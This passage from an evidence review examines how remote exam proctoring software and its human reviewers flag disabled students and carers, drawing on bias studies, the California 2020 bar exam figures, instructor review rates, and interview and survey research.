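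The figures behind that average range from 0.66 per cent in one collection to 22 per cent in another. The racial gap also varied. In one collection the program failed for 20 per cent of comparisons involving Black people and 13 per cent of those involving white people. In another the figures were 23 and 22 per cent, and in a third it failed slightly more often for white people. Turning the head up to about 60 degrees made fairly little difference, but changing the lighting made a large one. The head-turning result is mildly reassuring for students who hold their heads at an angle, but only about identity checks, because Burgess and colleagues did not test gaze detection. They also ran the program on photographs, not on students taking exams.

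The companies' own tests are more recent and more favourable. Klum and Smetters (2022), in *Algorithm Fairness and Respondus Monitor Proctoring*, ran Respondus's software on 45,186 videos of 3,011 paid participants answering questions. It wrongly reported the person as missing 92 times. When Respondus repeated the test on the same videos in 2025, the newer software made 18 such errors, a rate of 0.04 per cent. The Louisville figures may therefore overstate the gap in today's product.

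But the videos show people chatting to a camera, who don't behave like people taking an exam. Klum and Smetters acknowledge that nobody in them rests their head on their hands. They also excluded every case in which the person really had left the picture. Respondus plans to add a newer set of videos that includes information on disability. Those videos should show whether the software can find disabled people's faces, but not whether it flags them for moving.

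According to the University of Alabama's *Important Respondus Monitor Announcement*, Respondus switched off face detection for all the university's users because of concerns about how it worked. The announcement is undated, so the decision may predate the improvements. Proctorio says outside auditors "found no measurable bias" in its face detection, and offers their reports to current and prospective customers. This claim, too, is about whether the software can find a face, and doesn't cover what happens when a student keeps turning away.

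### Whether reviewers reject false alerts

Proctoring companies rely on human reviewers to correct the software's mistakes. At Twente, six staff members reviewed the recordings without knowing which students had cheated. They caught one of the six cheaters and wrongly suspected one honest student. All six reviewers found it dull to watch whole recordings and switched to the moments Proctorio had highlighted, so its highlights largely determined what they saw.

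Duolingo, which runs an online English test that universities use in admissions, has tested its proctors more directly. In *When Machines Mislead*, Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025) planted false alerts in recordings of people who had already passed the test's security review. Each alert suggested that the test taker had copied text from elsewhere. The proctors did not know that any alerts were fake, and in early 2025 they rejected only 50 per cent of the planted ones.

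Duolingo then told proctors not to uphold an alert unless they saw suspicious behaviour in the video. In a second round that July, they rejected 71 per cent. The two rounds used different recordings, so the new guidelines may not account for the whole improvement. Proctors also rejected 13 per cent of real alerts, up from 9 per cent, and some of the test takers in those rejected alerts may have been cheating.

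For disabled test takers, the wording of the guidelines may matter more than these percentages. Both versions list "unusual body movements" and "irregular eye movements" as behaviour that supports an alert. Someone who rocks, or who has nystagmus, may show these throughout the test. A proctor who followed the guidelines carefully could therefore mistake these movements for supporting evidence and uphold a false alert. Belzak and colleagues did not test whether this happens.

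Controlled tests have found differences by nationality. In the first round, proctors rejected 68 per cent of the false alerts about Western test takers but 18 per cent of those about Chinese test takers. In the second, the figures were 87 and 71 per cent, although the groups were small. *Evaluating Fairness in AI-Assisted Remote Proctoring* (Belzak, Burstein and von Davier, 2025) found that proctors were more likely to report violations by test takers whose nationality was not similar to their own. It found no effect of the test taker's gender or age. Reviewers could misjudge unfamiliar disabilities in a similar way, but that is a guess.

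### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have compared the flags that disabled and non-disabled students get from the same software, which is the largest gap in the evidence. Kwapisz and colleagues write that proctoring technologies have been shown to "unfairly flag students with disabilities", but the support they describe consists of news reports, individual accounts and academic criticism.

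The Louisville data included some students with disabilities such as vision impairments, who may need to sit closer to the screen or further from it, but too few for a reliable analysis. The researchers recommended a much larger study across several universities. Universities already hold most of the necessary data, because their disability offices know who has registered and the software stores the flags. But most disabled students in the United States don't tell their college about their disability, so they would be counted as non-disabled. If the software flagged them more often too, the comparison would understate the gap.

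The findings on race and sex are a reason to expect a gap for disabled students, but they can't replace the missing study of those students. A widely used product gave one group several times as many flags as another, although the researchers could see no difference in behaviour. The cause was probably a failure to detect faces that were in plain view. Better face detection can fix that, but it can't prevent a flag for a tic, so we can't infer much about disability from the size of the racial gap or the progress since 2020.

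In the Louisville study, results for men and women looked similar until the researchers separated them by skin tone. An average for disabled students could mislead in the same way, because "disabled" is an even broader category. A student with dyslexia who uses no special software might get no extra flags, while a student with tics gets dozens.

### How people move and look when they think

Without that comparison, the best evidence that some disabled students move or look away more comes from clinical work. For several conditions this is nearly true by definition, because clinicians diagnose ADHD partly by fidgeting and leaving one's seat, autism partly by repetitive movements, and Tourette syndrome by tics. Some ADHD clinics also measure movement directly, using a camera that tracks a marker on the patient's head during a computerized attention test. The test resembles a proctored exam,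 but the clinic treats the movement as a symptom rather than a possible sign of cheating.

Much of this research concerns children, whose movements may differ from those of university students. The Health Research Authority's *Cognitive eye vergence in ADHD and ASD (v2)* describes a planned UK study that will include adults and measure eye movements, pupil size and head movements in people with ADHD and autism during attention tasks. The results may show how much these groups differ from one another, but not how often proctoring software would flag them, because a group can move more than average and still stay below a product's threshold, or exceed it only on the strictest setting.

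Nondisabled people look away too. Psychologists call this gaze aversion, and people tend to do it more as questions get harder. Shih and colleagues, who work at Duolingo, note that test takers may look at arbitrary spots while thinking, and that proctors may judge this less consistently than they judge plagiarism. Duolingo says its proctors have to judge whether someone is looking away to think or to cheat.

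Shih and colleagues also expect software to do this job poorly on its own. A webcam image doesn't show exactly where the screen is relative to the camera and the test taker, so the software would first need to be calibrated, usually by asking the person to look at a series of known points. Eleven proctors tried the company's gaze tool on 300 test sessions and gave it good ratings, but the researchers had not yet run the experiment that would measure its accuracy.

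Calibration would probably work least well for the people who most need it. The eyes of someone with nystagmus may never settle on the known points. In strabismus, or squint, the result depends on which eye the software follows. If one eye turns outward by 20 degrees and the software averages the two, its estimate will be off by 10 degrees. That is more than the roughly 8 degrees between the edge of the screen and the hidden sheet of notes in the earlier example.

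Eye conditions can also make people turn or tilt their heads. *PoseGaze-AHP* (2025) is a set of simulated heads, built from clinical data, for training AI to diagnose conditions from such postures. A proctoring program could treat the same postures as looking away. There appears to be no published test of how proctoring products perform for students with strabismus or nystagmus. Even glasses have had little attention. Klum and Smetters say a fair system should work equally well with or without glasses, but report results only for gender, age and skin tone.

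### How a small group can get a large share of the flags

Suppose 400 students take an exam and 20 cheat. Of the 380 honest students, 20 move constantly because of a disability. In the table, "flagged" means the software marks a student's recording for review. The numbers are invented, and real rates depend on the product and its settings.

| Group | Students | Share flagged | Number flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
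| Cheating | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Honest, ordinary movement | 360 | 10% | 36 |
| Honest, constant movement | 20 | 60% | 12 |
| Total | 400 | | 58 |

Only 10 of the 58 flagged students, about 17 per cent, cheated. A cheater is five times as likely to be flagged as an honest student who moves an ordinary amount, but there are so many more honest students that even a low error rate among them produces most of the flags.

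The students who move constantly are more likely to be flagged than the cheaters. They make up about 5 per cent of the honest students but 25 per cent (12 of 48) of the honest students flagged.

If 80 students cheated instead of 20, and 300 honest students moved an ordinary amount, about half of the flagged students (40 of 82) would be cheaters. That is much better, but a student who moves constantly would still have a 60 per cent chance of being flagged.

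If only 20 students cheat, as before, but the company improves its face detection and halves the error rate for ordinary students to 5 per cent, the number of honest students flagged falls from 48 to 30. The company can truthfully report a large improvement, but the 12 flagged students who move constantly now make up 40 per cent of the honest students flagged, up from 25 per cent. Instructors who hear that the flags have become more reliable may also be less inclined to believe these students' explanations.

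A test that reported only the average flag rate would not reveal these differences between groups. In the original example, the software flags 13 per cent of honest students overall but 60 per cent of those in one group. A random sample of 30 students, the size of the Twente experiment, would probably include only one or two who move constantly.

A smaller difference would be harder to find. If the software flagged 20 per cent of these students and 10 per cent of the others, researchers would need about 200 students in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. With one such student in every 20, they would have to record about 4,000 randomly chosen students to include 200 of them, more than ten times as many as in the Louisville study.

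## How often flags are raised, reviewed and upheld in real exams

The most complete flag figures from a real exam appear to be those for the October 2020 California bar exam, which 8,920 people took online. An exam that size could have shown whether disabled examinees got more flags than others, but the State Bar, which licenses lawyers in California, released only totals. The main figures from elsewhere, which come from ProctorU and an audit of the University of Iowa, cover how often anyone looked at the flags.

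### The October 2020 California bar exam

ExamSoft's software recorded examinees during California's first remote bar exam, a two-day test, and flagged moments for people to review afterwards. The State Bar of California counted 9,301 examinees, 8,920 of them online. A State Bar manager told the Committee of Bar Examiners that December that 3,190 of the online examinees, nearly 36 per cent, had flagged videos, according to ABA Journal's *Thousands of California bar exam takers have video files flagged for review*.

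The State Bar then sent 432 people a notice of a possible violation. ABA Journal's *While many jurisdictions had few or no online bar exam testing violations* reports that by 8 January 2021 the State Bar had upheld 47 of the notices and six were still pending. ABA Journal's *California releases bar exam results* reports that 376 were not upheld, which leaves three unaccounted for. For every 1,000 people who took the exam online, about 358 had their videos flagged, 48 received notices and 5 had violations upheld.

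Lawyers for the examinees said the notices cited eyes sometimes out of the webcam's view, audio that had not recorded, and absence from the computer. One man got a notice for using an electronic device after he phoned technical support about a crashed laptop.

Examinees had 10 days to respond to a notice, and according to Bloomberg Law, the State Bar would uphold it only on "clear and convincing evidence" that the examinee had broken a rule. Penalties ranged from a warning to a score of zero for the whole exam, and could include a negative mark on the character evaluation that applicants must pass to become lawyers.

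Some of the upheld cases were not cheating in the ordinary sense. Bloomberg Tax's *California Bar Exam Pass Rate Spikes in First-Ever Online Test* (2021) lists leaving the camera's view and having an electronic device, food or drink in the exam area. Examinees could ask for a hearing about food or drink, but not about leaving the camera's view or having a device. Disabled people may need to do any of these things, for example to use the toilet, treat low blood sugar or read a glucose monitor. An approved accommodation should have covered such needs, but the State Bar did not publish whether any of the 47 people had one.

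Accounts differ on how much human review came before the notices. Before the exam, the State Bar told the ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, that every flag would get at least four layers of human review, two by reviewers working with ExamSoft and the rest by State Bar staff, before the Bar found a violation. Cantil-Sakauye (2020), then the state's chief justice, repeated this assurance to law school deans. Afterwards Erin Joyce, a lawyer who represented examinees, told the ABA Journal that the notices had gone out without anyone reviewing the flagged files. The State Bar said its staff had reviewed the flagged videos first, and that managers then reviewed the videos of people who got notices.

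Joyce's account is hard to reconcile with the drop from 3,190 flagged examinees to 432 notices, which Bloomberg Tax attributes to manual review of the videos. But managers later rejected 87 per cent of the notices, which suggests that the staff review may have been quick.

### The same exam in other states

Other states also held remote bar exams that October, and released less. Only California published the number of people flagged.

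| State | Took the exam online | Notices or investigations | Outcome by early January 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 8,920 | 432 notices | 47 upheld, 6 pending |
| New York | 5,150 | 13 investigations | 9 closed without action, 4 pending |
| Florida | 2,186 | A "relatively small number" | Not published |
| Texas | 1,116 | Fewer than 20 notices | Not published |
| Tennessee | 677 | 6 scores withheld | Not published |

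If New York had acted against examinees at California's rate, it would have opened about 250 cases instead of 13. Examinees in California were surely not 19 times as likely to break the rules, so most of the difference probably comes from what each state's reviewers chose to pursue. ExamSoft told the ABA Journal that it gives clients "the basic parameters" for flagging and only the client decides what counts as a violation. Greg Sarab, who runs a rival exam software company, thought some states might have ignored behavior such as a glance off-screen while others sent notices for it.

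The same recording of an examinee whose eyes wander because of a disability could therefore have led to a formal accusation in one state and no action in another.

### How often instructors look at the flags

In May 2021, ProctorU (2021) announced that it would stop selling a service that recorded exams, flagged suspicious moments and left the review to the school. It would instead use trained human proctors for every session. It gave three reasons: schools were not consistently reviewing flagged sessions, the software made it more likely that students would be unfairly implicated, and the reviewing created too much work for instructors.

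The company's main evidence was that schools reviewed only about 11 per cent of the sessions its software had flagged. But in an opinion piece for Times Higher Education, the company wrote that schools were reviewing 11 per cent of the sessions it had recorded. EFF quotes a third version, in which about 10 per cent of faculty members reviewed the video of flagged students. If the software flagged a third of all sessions and schools looked only at those, reviewing 11 per cent of all recordings would mean reviewing a third of the flagged sessions rather than 11 per cent.

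ProctorU also had a commercial interest in the conclusion, since it sold live proctoring as the alternative. But the figure reflected badly on a product it had been selling for years, and the Iowa audit had a similar result.

Accounts of the Iowa audit usually simplify its 14 per cent figure. ProctorU cited it as the share of flagged sessions that faculty reviewed, and EFF as the share of faculty who reviewed their results. *Iowa universities plugging holes in massive transition to online* (Miller, 2020) gives more detail. The university's online education department had offered to review Proctorio's alerts for instructors, but 73 per cent of instructors in the fall 2019 online courses declined. Only 14 per cent of alerts in their courses were reviewed, compared with more than 90 per cent where the department did the reviewing.

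If alerts were spread evenly across courses, someone reviewed about a third of them. The audit shows that instructors who keep responsibility for reviewing alerts mostly don't do it, and that a university can get nearly all its alerts reviewed if it assigns them to staff whose job is to review them.

The auditors worried that cheating would go undetected, and the university responded by making departmental review the default. The Iowa Board of Regents' *Internal Audit Reports Issued* (2022) lists the follow-up to the audit as closed but gives no new review rate.

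No university appears to have published flag and review rates for 2025 or 2026. Universities do publish how many students use the software. CU Boulder's *Online Proctoring Needs Assessment*, for example, reports that 21 per cent of students used Proctorio in fall 2023, down from 34 per cent in spring 2021. The closest company data come from Duolingo's 2025 experiments on its proctors, which covered only alerts about copied text. In 2021 EFF asked every proctoring company to release how many videos people review and how many flags they dismiss at each stage.

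### What it takes to review every flag

ProctorU estimated that reviewing a 60-minute exam for a class of 150 can take nine hours. That is 3.6 minutes per student, so the reviewer must be skipping through the recordings, which would take 150 hours to watch in full.

The estimate looks about right for someone who watches only the flagged moments. In the Louisville study of Respondus Monitor, students averaged a little over two flags each, so a class of 150 would have about 320. If the reviewer needs one and a half to two minutes to find each moment, watch what led up to it and record a decision, the class would take 8 to 11 hours. Reviewing flags from four such exams in a term would take an instructor roughly a full working week.

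Some students' flags take much longer to review than others'. A student with frequent tics might get 60 flags in one exam, which at two minutes each would take two hours to review, about as long as the flags of 28 average students. Few instructors will spend that long, and they are more likely to watch three or four flags and assume the rest are the same, or to rely on the suspicion score. So the students whose disabilities produce the most flags are likely to get the least attention per flag.

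This calculation also leaves out the time needed to check whether the student has an accommodation, which can mean searching for an email from the disability office or writing to the student.

### When nobody looks, or the reviewer lacks context

The low review rates don't establish that instructors were punishing students on the basis of automated flags alone, though EFF took them as evidence that this happened "perhaps the majority of the time". An instructor who never opens the recordings may ignore the flags as well, so that honest students suffer no penalty and cheating students get away with it. ProctorU called this "record-and-ignore". Disabled students are at risk when an instructor skips the video but acts on a high suspicion score, or marks the student's work more warily from then on. Nobody has published how often this happens.

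Sending the flags to a central office, as Iowa did, solves the problem of nobody reviewing them, but the reviewers may not know about a student's accommodations. An instructor has usually received a notice of them, even if it doesn't explain the reasons. Staff in another department or at a proctoring company will have the notice only if someone passes it on.

Suppose a student with approved breaks leaves the room 40 minutes into an exam. The reviewer opens the flag, sees the student walk out, and confirms it. The flag is accurate, but the student is now under suspicion for something the university allowed. This would count as a success in a review rate like Iowa's because a person checked the flag.

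ProctorU's examples of harmless flags were a student rubbing their eyes and a dog barking. A trained person can easily dismiss these because the recording shows the explanation, but it usually doesn't show why someone keeps checking a phone or hums through an essay question. ProctorU told US senators that its proctors could distinguish disability-related behavior from attempts to get around the rules, but as EFF pointed out, it didn't explain how it trained them to do so.

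Under testing industry guidance that ProctorU quotes in its announcement, recorded proctoring is better than no proctoring only if people review all the videos and have detailed instructions on recognising suspicious behavior. These instructions could help a reviewer spot a hidden phone, but the reviewer would also need the list of accommodations to recognise a student's approved breaks.

### What the totals leave out

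EFF described nearly all of the California flags as false, because the State Bar cleared 98 per cent of the people flagged. Many of the flags were surely false, but clearing someone meant only that the State Bar had not proved a violation, and some examinees may have cheated in ways the video didn't capture. If 5 per cent of the people cleared had cheated, they would number about 157, more than three times the number of upheld cases.

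The upheld cases aren't a reliable count of cheating either, since they include people who had a drink on the desk. There is also no information about cheating among the 5,730 online examinees the software didn't flag. Where few people cheat, most of those flagged will be honest even if the software is fairly accurate, so a low upheld rate alone doesn't show that it was working badly.

The totals don't show how often disabled examinees were flagged or had flags upheld. Suppose 5 per cent of the online examinees, or 446 people, had accommodations. The software could have flagged all of them and about 32 per cent of everyone else, or none of them and about 38 per cent of everyone else, and the overall figure would still be the 36 per cent that the State Bar reported. Any number of the 47 upheld cases, from none to all, could have involved people with accommodations. The flag figures also exclude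 the 381 people who didn't take the exam online, some of whom may have made other arrangements because of a disability.

No published flag figures appear to separate examinees with accommodations from the rest. The State Bar of California came closest to examining the question after its February 2025 bar exam, which Meazure Learning ran and which had serious technical failures. Its *2025 February Bar Exam Notices* (2025) describe a review of whether 121 unsuccessful applicants with approved accommodations had actually received them. After considering the review, the Committee of Bar Examiners decided against further remedies for people who had failed. The review is legally privileged, so the State Bar did not have to publish its findings, and the notices include neither the findings nor any count of flags. The review also covered only people who failed, so it would have missed anyone who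 lost an approved break but passed.

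## What disabled students and carers report in interviews and surveys

No published flag figures separate disabled students from other students, so most of the evidence about how proctoring affects them comes from interviews and surveys. In November 2025 Kwapisz and colleagues published the most detailed study, based on interviews with 16 American students who had test accommodations. Surveys have covered many more students in less detail. Only one survey appears to compare how often disabled and other students think the software wrongly flagged them.

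### How the researchers ran the interviews

Participants had to be adult students at an American college or university, have used official accommodations in tests, and have taken a monitored exam in the previous two years. Both lockdown browsers and live proctors counted as monitoring, so the participants were not all describing the same kind of exam.

The researchers first recruited five students at their own university, the University of Washington, using a flyer sent through academic advisers, posters at the disability testing centre and social media posts. They recruited 13 more through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and dropped two who were ineligible. The study has no response rate because nobody knows how many eligible students saw the posters or the listing and did not respond.

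Each student talked to the lead researcher over Zoom for an hour and received $15 to $20. Fifteen of the 16 had a mental health or psychological disability, seven had a learning disability (a category that included ADHD), and seven had a physical disability. Six had a chronic health condition, three had sight loss and two had hearing loss. On average, each student fell into two and a half of these categories. Five had extra time, five had a person or program read the questions aloud, and three had approved breaks.

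Kwapisz and colleagues used reflexive thematic analysis, in which researchers label passages in the transcripts, group the labels into themes, and accept that their own judgement shapes the result. Another team might have grouped the same passages differently. Kwapisz's team coded the interviews in batches of about two students, met to agree on what each label meant, and stopped interviewing once the labels were clear and gave them enough to work with. They say they can't generalise from the interviews, and they did not try to recruit a balanced range of disabilities.

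Some of their questions were also leading. One asked what the student does during an exam to avoid being accused of cheating, which assumes that the student does something. The team excluded discussions of cheating prevention from the analysis, although some remarks about it appear in the results. The published account may therefore understate how many of the students saw a need for proctoring.

### The cycle of anxiety and flags

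Kwapisz and colleagues propose that monitoring can set off a cycle of anxiety. A student who feels watched becomes anxious. Anxious people tend to shift in their seats, turn their heads and look around, and proctoring treats these movements as suspicious. The student knows this and worries about being misunderstood, so they try to sit still and keep looking at the screen. That takes attention away from the questions, which makes the student more frustrated and anxious.

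P14 (the researchers refer to students by number) is the student with ADHD whose hand-flapping got worse under monitoring, and comes closest to describing the whole cycle. During a proctored exam, P14 had a panic attack, with a racing heart, a dry mouth and an urge to run away from the desk. P14 considered giving up, but carried on because they had long wanted to get a PhD. P14 also wanted to close their eyes for a while to picture the material, but wondered whether someone would find that suspicious.

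Other students described parts of the cycle. P6 had been flagged for stimming and for moving out of the camera's view, and worried that an involuntary movement would hurt his result. P11 worried about looking down at scrap paper, which the exam allowed. Seven of the 16 students said their concentration suffered because they were anxious or busy controlling their movements.

The students also took precautions. P2, who bites her nails, put a sign on the wall telling herself to keep her hands out of her mouth. P5 sat up straight and tried to stay in view of the camera, and P4 stared at the screen. If such precautions work, the software raises few flags and the recording looks normal, even though the student spent much of the exam controlling their posture, gaze and movements. Researchers have not yet compared flag counts, and such a comparison would not measure this effort.

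The evidence shows that some students experience each step of the cycle. It is weaker on how the steps connect, because the researchers assembled the cycle from different people's accounts and did not measure students' movement or marks. Only a few of the published quotations come from students who say they were flagged; most are about the fear of being flagged.

The students also had sources of anxiety besides the monitoring. Twelve said that tests in general made them anxious or stressed, and three others weren't asked. Some blamed software failures or the high stakes of the exam. One student, P3, found it arbitrary that some of her courses used proctoring and others did not.

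Without a comparison group, it is also hard to know how much of this is particular to disabled students. For *I didn't even want to turn my head*, Chaudhry, Mann and colleagues (2022) interviewed 14 university students in Canada who were not selected for having a disability. These students' main worries were also being wrongly flagged and other technical problems, and the title quotes one who was too scared of the professor to turn their head. But a student with ADHD may be unable to keep still however hard they try, while a student without a disability usually can. To find out how much the cycle lowers marks, researchers would need the same students to take comparable exams with and without the camera.

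### What happens when students try to explain

P17 uses a screen magnifier and leans towards the screen to see better. During one exam, a live proctor flagged her for clicking on the magnifier and for moving closer. She explained why she did both, but the proctor said they were only following procedure, and the exam ended partway through when she reached the maximum number of flags. She was allowed to retake it, and a more lenient proctor flagged her less often.

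This is P17's account, and nobody compared the two recordings. If it is accurate, the outcome depended largely on which proctor she got. She also said that she usually gets more flags than her classmates, which she knows from talking to them after tests. She tries to keep still, but in a long exam she forgets and leans in again.

P2 needed to go to the bathroom to change a wet diaper but could not find a way to tell the proctor, so she finished the exam without changing. Other students spoke aloud when they stood up, hoping someone would hear. P9, who is blind and took exams at a testing centre, could not tell whether the room had cameras. She wanted to hear a voice or some background noise so that she would know a person was there.

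Participants P11, P13 and P17 all lost exam time to technical faults. When P11 asked an instructor for help with the software, the instructor sent them to the company. P11 thought a paper exam would have been better. Losing time directly affects students who get extra time, because they need it for reading or writing.

P8, who could not concentrate on camera, got permission to take exams without video, the only such case in the study. This addressed the cause of the distress, whereas allowing breaks or movement would have left P8 on camera. But P8 had to recognise the problem and describe it to someone who could change the settings, and a student who thinks everyone feels that way may never ask.

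### Why some students accept monitoring

P2, who had to sit through an exam in a wet diaper, was also one of the clearest supporters of online exams. She had taken a quiz from a hospital bed and said that students who are often ill would previously have missed so much that they might have had to drop out. She was used to people watching her to make sure she didn't fall, and exam monitoring felt to her like an extension of that.

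P6 and P8 saw their loss of privacy as something they gave up to take an exam at home. P12 had agreed to the monitoring and felt bound by that agreement. P16 described panic but also said it was possible to forget about being monitored. P13, who had worked with his university's IT staff to limit what the software could access, thought the balance between security and accommodation was about as good as it could be.

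Several students also thought proctoring was needed to prevent cheating. P17 was one of them, despite what had happened to her, because classmates had openly told her they were using ChatGPT for their work. She wanted to use her accommodations without being flagged. Concern about cheating is common among students generally. Woldeab and Brothen (2024) analysed 1,364 surveys of undergraduates and concluded that cheating makes a course seem less legitimate to students.

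P2's argument supports exams that students can take from home or hospital, and such exams don't always need a webcam. It supports monitoring only if the university would otherwise refuse to hold the exam remotely. Many universities might refuse, and then a student in hospital would have to choose between a proctored exam and no exam. Some of the acceptance of proctoring was closer to resignation. P5 said that students don't really have a choice because everyone now uses online proctoring.

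A larger survey found that acceptance of proctoring software has grown. In *Re-Examining the Examiners*, Hutchinson, Ly and colleagues (2026) questioned 127 Americans in August and September 2024, repeating a 2020 survey of 102 students. More than 70 per cent thought the software struck an acceptable balance between privacy and academic integrity, up from 41 per cent, and more than 75 per cent thought it was a good solution for remote exams, up from 50 per cent. Respondents were also more comfortable with eye tracking, one of the features most likely to affect disabled students.

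The two groups were quite different, however. In 2020, 72 per cent of respondents were aged 18 to 24. In 2024, only about a fifth were students, and many of the rest had presumably taken exams for work. Hutchinson and colleagues found no difference in privacy attitudes between students and non-students in their sample, but it included fewer than 30 students, so they could have missed a difference. They also asked whether people had taken the exam with accommodations, but they don't report those respondents separately in the main results, so the growing acceptance may not extend to disabled students.

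The same researchers collected about 3,500 online reviews of proctoring browser extensions, which averaged 1.5 stars out of five. People who write reviews are often angry, which may not be true of people who sign up for paid surveys. The gap between the two results shows how much findings depend on who answers, and this is equally true of studies of disabled students.

### What surveys add about how common the problems are

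In *New Online Accommodations Are Not Enough*, Gin, Pais and colleagues surveyed students in online science courses at a large American research university in spring 2021. They had already interviewed 66 disabled science, technology, engineering and maths students at seven universities about the sudden move online in 2020. They recruited those students by writing to 150 directors of disability offices, seven of whom agreed to pass on the invitation.

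In those earlier interviews, seven of the 66 students mentioned problems with proctoring technology. One, who has Crohn's disease and would normally get toilet breaks, stayed in the chair because leaving might look like cheating. Another, whose accommodations were mostly meant to reduce anxiety, saw their own face being recorded whenever they looked up for the next question. Kwapisz and colleagues cite this account as an earlier description of the same cycle.

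The team contacted 127 instructors about the 2021 survey, and 38 agreed to send it to their classes. Of the 2,175 students who completed it, 114 were registered with the disability office, and 59 of these felt that they were not properly accommodated. The researchers gave a list of possible problems to the 45 of those 59 who had also met new difficulties in online learning. Video proctoring software was the most common choice, at 62 per cent, ahead of finding a distraction-free place for tests, at 56 per cent, and instructors who did not recognise an accommodation, at 49 per cent.

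The 62 per cent is 28 of the 45 students who got the question. Those 28 are about a quarter of the 114 registered students, though the true share could be higher because the other 69 did not get the question. Even a quarter is well above the seven in 66 from the interviews. Part of the rise may be real, since instructors had another year to adopt proctoring, but people also tick more items on a list than they mention unprompted. The survey item covers any trouble with proctoring software, so it could mean a crash, a flag or distress at being filmed.

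Some of these students had new accommodations for online learning, most commonly more test time, flexible deadlines, recorded classes, flexible attendance and note-taking services. None of these changes how proctoring works.

*Out of my control* (Pokorny, Ballen and colleagues, 2023) reports 375 responses from students in 11 biology courses at three American universities, also collected in spring 2021. Among the 264 students who rated all ten concerns on a list, 68 per cent were very concerned that the software would wrongly flag them, and 53 per cent were very concerned that the professor would. Most of these students presumably had no disability, so fear of false flags is widespread.

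The survey did not ask specifically about disability, but 22 students mentioned a disability or a medical or mental health condition in their written answers. Fifteen of the 22 described harm to their mental health. One student with ADHD often looks around the room to think and always worries about being flagged for it. Another finishes tests as early as possible to escape the monitoring. P5, who took part in the later interviews, did the same.

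Fifteen out of 22 is a high proportion, but students who mention a disability without being asked are probably the ones it had caused trouble for. Others in the same courses may have had disabilities and seen no reason to mention them. The answers are therefore better evidence of the kinds of harm than of how many disabled students are harmed.

### The one survey that compares disabled and other students

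In 2021 student representatives at the University of Texas at Austin drafted a resolution calling for a ban on proctoring software, and supported it with a survey of 828 students. The *Joint Resolution in Support of Abolishing the Use of Invasive Proctoring Software*, from UT Austin Student Government and Senate of College Councils, reports that 39 per cent of disabled students said they believed the software had wrongly flagged them at least once, compared with 21 or 22 per cent of other students (the resolution gives both figures).

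The resolution doesn't give the number of disabled respondents, but its percentages allow a rough estimate. Of all students, 23 per cent believed they had been wrongly flagged. If everyone answered the question, that figure fits best with disabled students making up between 6 and 11 per cent of respondents, or about 50 to 90 people. Even with only 50 disabled respondents, a gap of 17 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance.

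Bias is a bigger worry than chance. The survey came from organisations campaigning against the software, and the resolution gives no response rate. Students who felt wronged had more reason to answer. If that was especially true of disabled students, the survey would exaggerate the gap.

The figures also measure whether students believe they were flagged. A student may learn of a flag only if the instructor raises it or a proctor steps in during the exam. Someone with tics who knows that movement can lead to flags might wrongly assume they were flagged. Someone else might have been flagged many times without knowing, because the instructor never opened the report or never mentioned it. The true rates could therefore be above or below 39 and 22 per cent, and the gap could be wider or narrower.

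The survey still comes closest to the missing comparison between disabled and non-disabled students. With the students' consent, the university could have checked their answers against the reports in Proctorio, the program that UT courses mostly used.

The written comments are consistent with the statistics but can't confirm them. A student with ADHD wrote that they were often flagged for fidgeting or looking around the room. Another student, who takes medication for a disability, found the software so distracting that they would rather take the exam in person in front of the teacher. But P2 valued being able to take a quiz from hospital, so neither remote exams nor a return to the classroom would suit every disabled student.

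### Parents and other carers

Carers appear only briefly in these studies. No survey seems to report results for carers separately, so there is no figure for how often the software flags them or how many avoid proctored exams.

Of the 305 students who told Pokorny and colleagues about their exam conditions at home, 44 per cent mentioned noise or distraction from other people. One listed a dog, family members talking, passing traffic and children screaming outside. The 44 per cent includes students with noisy roommates, who can at least ask them to be quiet, whereas a parent alone with a toddler has to respond to the child.

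One Texas student wrote that professors had told the class to stop the exam and explain any background noise, even a relative opening and closing a door. A carer who followed this rule would lose exam time with every interruption. One respondent to the survey by Hutchinson and colleagues reported being flagged for a garbage truck and for children screaming in the street.

One parent in that survey preferred remote exams because of the cost of petrol and car maintenance and the need to look after a spouse and children. A parent without childcare may be unable to travel to a testing centre, but taking an exam at home risks an interruption on camera. P2 described much the same trade-off.

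Two of the students Kwapisz and colleagues interviewed, P8 and P12, worried less about flags than about their children's privacy. P12 didn't mind showing a clean, ordinary room but didn't want children or friends on camera against their will. P8 trusted the university with the recording but didn't want the children to feel they had no privacy during the exam. Neither was describing a case where the software had flagged them for caregiving.

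### Students whom the studies are likely to miss

Kwapisz and colleagues and Gin and colleagues both asked only registered students about disability, which leaves out the majority of disabled students, who never tell their college. Gin and colleagues note that registration requires a diagnosis, which is harder for people on low incomes and in communities of colour to get. They therefore think their survey undercounts disabled students who lack proper support.

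Pokorny and colleagues did not limit their survey to registered students, and the Texas students apparently didn't either, so both surveys probably include some students who never registered. Neither survey reports those students' answers separately, so we can't tell whether students without accommodations have a worse time than those with them. They might, because they have no approved breaks or extra time, but they might also have milder conditions that cause fewer flags.

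Surveys sent to a class also miss students who have already dropped it, who could include disabled students who left after a bad first exam. One Texas student wrote that they would drop any course that used Proctorio, though their reason was privacy.

The results are also hard to combine because each team wrote its own questions. In *Students' Experiences with Online Proctoring*, Woldeab and Brothen (2026) describe the lack of a standard questionnaire as a gap in the field and develop one using samples of 321 and 123 students. Adding questions about disability, registration and caring to such a questionnaire would let researchers compare these groups across universities.

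Some students have an accommodation but choose not to use all of it. One told Healthy Debate (2021), a Canadian publication, that she holds back for fear of being accused of cheating. Students like her are easy to overlook because university records would show that they have approved accommodations and perhaps few flags.

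## Individual cases and complaints

The students in the interview studies are anonymous, and readers often can't tell which company ran their exams. Press reports and formal complaints usually name the exam and the people involved, so it is easier to work out who did what. In the best documented cases, a live proctor or an exam rule harmed the candidate, and software flags played little or no part. Some journalists have still retold these cases as stories about AI, and one story about software flags was not based on any student who had been flagged.

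### Approved breaks refused during the LSAT

Brown and colleagues publish Courtney Bergan's account of taking the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), in which a remote proctor refused Bergan's approved breaks. They include no reply from ProctorU or from the Law School Admission Council, which runs the test, so it is unclear why the proctor refused the breaks. The proctor may never have been sent a list of them, or may have had the list and ignored it, which would point to a problem with training or supervision.

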